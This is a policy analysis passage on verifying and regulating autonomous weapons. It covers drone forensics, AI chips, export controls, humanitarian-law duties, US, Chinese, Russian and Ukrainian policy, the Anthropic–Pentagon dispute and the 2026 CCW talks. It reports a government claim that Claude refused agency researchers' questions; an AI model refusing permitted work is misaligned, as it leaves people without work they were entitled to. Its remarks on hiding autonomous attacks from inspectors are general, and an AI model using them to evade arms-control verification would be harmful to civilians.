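Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, and lose so many that investigators have plenty to examine. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and software, and investigators can use its parts to trace where it came from. Police forces already do similar work, and INTERPOL has published a framework for first responders and digital forensics specialists who deal with drone incidents.

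Investigators of the July 2026 Zaporizhzhia attack relied on the drones' lack of antennas and on unencrypted code they recovered. Kallenborn considers a drone's inability to receive commands strong evidence that it operated autonomously. By itself, though, that inability shows only that nobody was steering the drone, so the investigators also needed the code.

Kallenborn notes that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that investigators have no reference copies of the drones' software for comparison. Investigators also often work for the accused state's enemy, so the accused state can claim that they planted or altered the evidence. An independent body would be more credible if it received the wreckage quickly and a documented chain of custody covered every step from the crash site.

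Code that allows a drone to choose a target also does not prove that the drone chose its own target in a particular attack. The function may have been switched off, and if the drone did not store its settings, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage.

Reaction speed is useful evidence in a few cases. If a drone turns towards a vehicle 50 milliseconds after the vehicle comes into view, far faster than even expert racing pilots react, software almost certainly started the turn. But observers on the ground rarely know exactly when the drone's camera could first see the vehicle. Terminal guidance can also react this fast while following a target that a person chose. A slow reaction doesn't show that a person was in control, because software can be programmed to delay.

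The behaviour of a group of drones is also hard to interpret. Kallenborn argues that individual operators are unlikely to be controlling every drone in a group of hundreds, though he acknowledges that preset routes can have a similar effect. Altmann proposes investigating attacks that seem to need unrealistically many operators. But if 200 drones hit 200 moving vehicles within a minute and each approval took 10 seconds, 34 operators would be enough, which is a large but possible team. Drones that adapt to losses are probably coordinating, but a person may still have selected every target.

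Speed and group behaviour are therefore better grounds for opening an investigation than for deciding its outcome. Inspectors could use them to choose which sealed records to request. If the state had no record for an attack by 200 drones, or its records showed only two operators, inspectors would have much stronger grounds for suspicion.

### Does a missing AI chip rule out autonomy?

Kallenborn acknowledges that finding a chip designed for AI in a drone does not prove that the drone is autonomous, since many uses of such chips keep a person in control. He adds that the absence of one "would provide strong evidence that the system lacks autonomous capabilities". This claim is too broad, because older weapons such as the original Phalanx and the Harpy select their own targets without AI chips. Their rules are simple enough to run on ordinary processors.

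The claim is stronger for drones that have to recognise vehicles with a camera, because this takes far more computing. Suppose that 10 percent of a group of recovered drones can choose their own targets, that 5 percent of these have no AI chip, and that 60 percent of the other drones have none. The chance that a drone without a chip is autonomous is:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.9 percent

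Finding no AI chip reduces the probability that the weapon is autonomous from 10 percent to less than 1 percent, which is strong evidence against autonomy. But if the autonomous weapons in the group home in on radar signals and none has an AI chip, the probability that an autonomous weapon lacks a chip is 1 instead of 0.05. Finding no chip then raises the probability of autonomy from 10 percent to about 16 percent.

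Ordinary processors can also run small neural networks. The Delft racing drone's learned control network ran on its normal flight controller. Recognising objects takes much more computing, but a drone looking for a parked aircraft needs to process far fewer images a second than one chasing a car. Investigators should therefore ask whether the processor they found could have done the task, not whether its maker sold it as an AI chip.

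Gubrud and Altmann would exclude certain very simple systems, such as mines and heat-seeking missiles, from the treaty's definition by treating them as "automatic". The more old weapons a treaty excluded, the more useful Kallenborn's test would become. But a state could then build a weapon that follows simple rules and argue that it was exempt too.

### Controls on chips and software

Governments could also try to keep the parts of autonomous weapons away from those who might misuse them. Research on AI agreements has concentrated on the chips in large data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe security features inside these chips, and devices attached to them, that could show what the chips are being used for. They believe these could eventually support reliable verification, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has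 not been rigorously tested.

These methods apply to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Training a network to recognise vehicles takes far less computing. In the earlier example, a single small processor could do it in about 35 days, so checks under an agreement on large data centres would not detect it. Such an agreement could affect the large models that help officers search intelligence for targets, but not the detector on a drone.

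Fujimoto and Benz suggest limits on computing specifically for military AI. They suspect that the amount of computing is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this. One difficulty is that an autonomous drone with a small detection network needs little computing to be dangerous.

Another option is to control what each chip can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers ways to ensure that chips run only under agreed oversight, but notes that these probably need better chip security. NSCAI proposed that weapons makers add standard features to prevent unauthorised people from using or reprogramming advanced weapons. Such features could help against thieves, but would do little against a government that owned the weapon and whose engineers could change the software.

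Export controls can make chips more expensive and harder to buy in quantity, but Russia still gets Nvidia processors for its drones through grey-market suppliers. Manufacturers of cameras, robots and cars also use similar processors. Software is even harder to control. NSCAI points out that AI algorithms are often open-source, have civilian uses and are easy to pass on. A network with 5 million weights of 8 bits each takes up 5 megabytes, which is small enough to email.

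Labelled combat footage is scarcer than either, and Ukraine already restricts who may train models on its collection. Other owners of such data could do the same, which might slow a group that wanted its weapon to recognise a particular tank. It would not stop a group that wanted its weapon to recognise people or cars, because pictures of both are easy to find online.

The people who build and use the weapons may be a better source of information. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to start. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Gubrud and Altmann want treaty members to make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. They also argue that a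 state could hardly conceal the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons need. That is plausible for a swarm of large aircraft, but a small team testing drones in a field would look much like the many companies already testing drones in Ukraine.

### Building confidence without a treaty

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. In the others, states could raise concerns with each other, had to report on themselves or accepted independent verification. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

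An agreement can affect behaviour without verification. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although neither has compliance measures. But an army gives up little by not blinding enemy soldiers, while Russia and Ukraine have strong reasons to want drones that need no operator. Cluster munitions may be a closer comparison. According to Wan and colleagues, 111 states signed the convention against them and the ban has damaged the reputation of those who use them, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have used them.

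The talks under the CCW have not produced an inspection system either. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked each state to investigate incidents internally and encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that negotiators had deleted a requirement for a weapon's effects to be "traceable" and explainable to the people responsible for its use. When the group's chair summarised its adopted text in September 2026, he did not mention verification, according to a machine-generated transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States could still add verification during the two further years of work they agreed on in November.

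In the meantime, states could use confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust through openness instead of binding limits. Altmann suggests that states exchange information about the types and sizes of their remotely controlled weapons and let others observe exercises. NSCAI recommended talks with Russia and China about how AI could escalate a crisis, and a joint promise that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that nobody could verify the promise, but thought the promise could still make each country less afraid of what the others were building.

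The attack-record scheme could also start without a treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. Suppose a drone hits a petrol station and the government responsible says its pilot was aiming at a military truck. If the government had deposited the video's code on the day of the attack, it could later release the video and prove that nobody had edited it since. This would help settle a dispute, but a government that chose which videos to release would pick those that supported its case. The measure would be much more convincing if the intermediary picked some records at random.

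A joint exercise would be a sensible first step. Altmann mentions the cooperation between Britain and Norway on nuclear verification as a model. Two states could fly a few hundred mock attacks with glass boxes on their drones, jam some of the links and let one team try to hide autonomous attacks from the other. They would learn how often records kept honestly are incomplete and how many of the hidden attacks inspectors find, without having to reveal anything about a real war.

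## Laws, military policy and treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war already apply to anyone who uses them. A commander has to judge in advance every attack the weapon might make, which is realistic only with narrow limits on its targets, area and running time. Around 100 countries want a treaty with binding rules for these weapons. The United States and Russia oppose this, and in November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two more years on a text that may or may not bind them.

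### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the formal name for the laws of war, gives an attacker three main duties:

- distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time;
- proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage;
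- precautions: do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it would break either of the other rules.

People must carry out these duties, whatever software the weapon contains. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. When they activate the weapon, they must therefore judge all the strikes it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active.

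UNIDIR's 2026 compendium of scenarios raises legal questions like these for wars between states and for civil wars. Governments can compare their answers without revealing sensitive information. The following imaginary case raises similar questions.

At 06:00 a commander releases six drones over a three-kilometre stretch of road. For the next 40 minutes they may attack any armoured troop carrier they recognise, without a person approving each attack. An observation drone has just shown that there are no civilians on the road.

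An enemy troop carrier is a military objective by nature, but some armies use the same type of vehicle as an ambulance, which the law protects. The drones can spare an ambulance only if their software recognises the red cross on its roof, even under mud or snow. Adding lorries to the list of targets would make distinction harder, because a requisitioned farm lorry is a military objective only while the army is using it.

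Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. In an autonomous weapon, the confidence score at which the software accepts a label partly determines how much doubt is acceptable, and an engineer may have set that score months before the attack.

Proportionality depends on what is near the target. Suppose one of the carriers stops beside a bus at 06:20. Destroying the carrier offers the same military advantage as before, but the expected harm to civilians is far greater. A pilot could see the bus and wait, but the commander had to allow for that possibility at 06:00, before either vehicle had arrived.

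Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. If the whole 40 minutes counted as one attack, the commander could weigh the total harm against the total advantage. Suppose the drones destroy six carriers and the strike beside the bus kills 12 civilians. The average of two deaths per carrier might look acceptable even if that one strike was not. The ICRC would let the commander take a larger aim into account only if the strikes belong together, as when several drones destroy the radars of one air-defence network.

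As a precaution, the commander could cut the 40 minutes to ten, or keep watching the road and recall the drones when the bus appears. In the ICRC's view, instructions given beforehand are not enough, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues as long as cancelling is feasible. If jamming cuts the radio link needed for a recall, lawyers could still ask whether the commander should have released the drones where civilians might arrive.

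### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Besides setting a standard for human judgment, it requires realistic testing and weapons designed to complete attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them.

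Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and select only objects as targets, such as the Phalanx, do not need this senior review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

The White House has ordered an update of the Directive, but the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest published, so the main requirements have not changed. However, the Pentagon now has fewer independent testers, and its lawyers have less time to review counter-drone weapons. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth also told the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion.

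That wording does not repeal the Directive, but the Directive is a department's order to its own staff, and the department can rewrite it. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" without further terms has no guarantee that the requirement for senior review, or any other part of the policy, will remain in force.

### China, Russia and Ukraine

In a 2022 paper for the CCW expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns and develops by itself. On the most natural reading, the ban covers only weapons with all five. It would then allow an attack drone that chose its own targets, as long as a human could switch it off. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would restrict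 China very little.

In its papers for the same group, Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. If investigators are right about the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Russia's version of control can mean choosing a place and a list of objects before launch.

Ukraine has published detailed rules on who may train software on its combat data and export the results, but they do not settle when a drone may attack without a person's approval. Given the tests in Crimea that Fedorov described, Ukraine's practice is moving faster than its public policy, and an ally that shares its data has few written commitments on such attacks to hold Ukraine to.

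### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can try to set their own limits. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude, and it refused. On 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department. According to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Anthropic's refusal was the reason for the designation.

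The Pentagon's two arguments concern authority and reliability. On authority, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". On reliability, the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

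ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because of concerns that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In court, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company also argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

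The courts have reached opposite results because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one of them and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other. The majority held that this law does not require a hostile motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to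 agree to a rehearing, but the designation stands for now.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute is mostly about who may decide on such uses later. Anthropic's terms would affect software that helps officers find targets in large amounts of intelligence, but they would have little effect on drones that choose their own targets, because those can use small neural networks from other developers.

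### A draft treaty in two parts

The CCW expert group follows what diplomats call the "two-tier approach". The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects users can't predict or limit. The second would allow the others, subject to rules about human judgement and control. For example, the first tier would probably cover a drone that rewrote its own target list during a mission, while the second would cover one that attacks only tanks, inside a marked area and for 20 minutes.

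The basic limits on autonomous weapons are less controversial than the long dispute over them suggests. In 2023 the UN group of governmental experts on these weapons, which included the United States and Russia, adopted a report by consensus. It concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and that they should, "when necessary", limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its use. The wording "when necessary" lets each state decide how strict to be.

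The ICRC wants both parts to go further, by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The expert group's draft of December 2025 did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, so its first part mostly restated what the law already forbids.

### The November 2026 conference

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the proposal.

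The main dispute was over the wording of the mandate. Some delegations would not accept "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference ended early on 21 November.

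Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted one completed by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

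The mandate goes further than the outcome of the previous review conference. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that in 2021 the members only sent the subject back to the experts, who now have an instrument to write and a deadline. But the consensus rule has not changed, so any state that refused to "negotiate" in November can block a binding protocol in 2028.

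Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW. In the 1990s, when CCW talks produced only partial limits on landmines, a group of willing states wrote a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. The General Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents could not stop it from starting similar talks. The treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

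### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty can point out that existing law already covers new weapons. An attack on a bus full of civilians is also illegal when software selects the target. At the 2021 conference, the United States said it preferred a non-binding text, which would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour. States can agree on such a text sooner than on a treaty and revise it as the technology changes. A badly written ban could also rule out a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the shells an army would otherwise fire.

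Supporters reply that the general duties leave too much open. In the imaginary case, one careful commander might let the drones search for targets for ten minutes and another for five hours, and each could claim to have weighed the risk. The ICRC notes that the ban on indiscriminate attacks also covered mines, but mines still had unacceptable effects on civilians until states adopted specific rules. It also argues that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people will be most effective if states agree on it before they develop them. States did this with blinding lasers in 1995, but they may have little time left to do it for drones that target people.

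But the history of mines also supports the sceptics. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. A binding treaty may not survive if its members come to believe they need the weapon it bans.

On balance, the case for a treaty is strongest where a simple rule can replace a difficult judgement. Another general promise to respect the laws of war would add almost nothing. Under a rule against letting software select people as targets, engineers would know what not to build and soldiers would know which mode not to switch on. The rule would be useful even if some states did not join, because those that did could refuse to buy such weapons or to train software for them.

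### Which rule for which technology

Limits on targets suit machine vision, limits on scale suit swarms, and rules about approval suit uncrewed jets that fly with a pilot.

| Technology | Possible rule | What armed forces would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine vision | Software may select only objects that are military by nature, and never people | Leave people, lorries and civilian buildings off the target list |
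| Swarms | Fixed limits on the number of attacks, the area and the time | Split a long operation into short ones, with a new human decision before each |
| Human-machine teaming | A person approves each specific target | Hold fire when the link fails |

None of these rules would affect most of the AI-enhanced drones now flying in Ukraine. The ICRC's definition explicitly excludes drones that only follow a target their pilot has marked, so Ukraine could accept the first rule and keep using terminal guidance.

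The first rule would limit what a drone may do after it recognises an object. The software could still point out a lorry to a pilot, but could not attack it by itself. An autonomous attack on a petrol station would be illegal whether or not the enemy's army was refuelling there. An attack on a tank could still kill its crew, since the rule concerns which objects the software may attack by itself.

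The ban on selecting people would limit armies more, because infantry hold much of the front. But software is also least able to follow the law when it targets people. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk, so even a network that recognised the flag perfectly could not tell from it whether soldiers were surrendering. The ICRC adds that using many such weapons at once could amount to denying quarter, the war crime of leaving no survivors, if they kept striking soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering.

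For swarms, the risk grows with the number of drones as well as with time. Suppose that each drone searches its own square kilometre and that a civilian vehicle enters each square once every 50 minutes on average:

expected civilian vehicles = drones × minutes / 50

Eight drones that search for half an hour would meet an average of 4.8 vehicles, and the chance of meeting at least one is over 99 percent. Three drones that search for ten minutes would meet an average of 0.6, and the chance falls to 45 percent. A limit on search time alone would let an army compensate by launching more drones.

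A limit on the number of attacks is harder to apply. If a swarm of eight drones is allowed three attacks and a radio failure splits it into two groups, each group could make three. Assigning one attack to each of three drones before launch would prevent this, but no other drone could replace one of the three if it crashed, so armies would lose some of the flexibility that made them want a swarm.

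The ICRC goes further and argues that complex swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature if they learn and people can predict their behaviour only as probabilities. This seems too broad, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. If everything the drones could reach is a military target, it matters little which drone attacks which target. The argument is convincing where civilians are present, because the commander then needs to know much more than which area the swarm will cover.

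In human-machine teaming, a rule requiring human approval of attacks would turn the US Air Force's current policy for collaborative combat aircraft into an obligation that a later defence secretary could not simply drop. The rule would have to define approval as a decision about one particular target, not an area or a type of target, and include an exception for stopping incoming missiles. It would change little on a quiet patrol with a good radio link. Military powers are likely to resist it because heavy jamming could prevent their aircraft from getting approval to attack.
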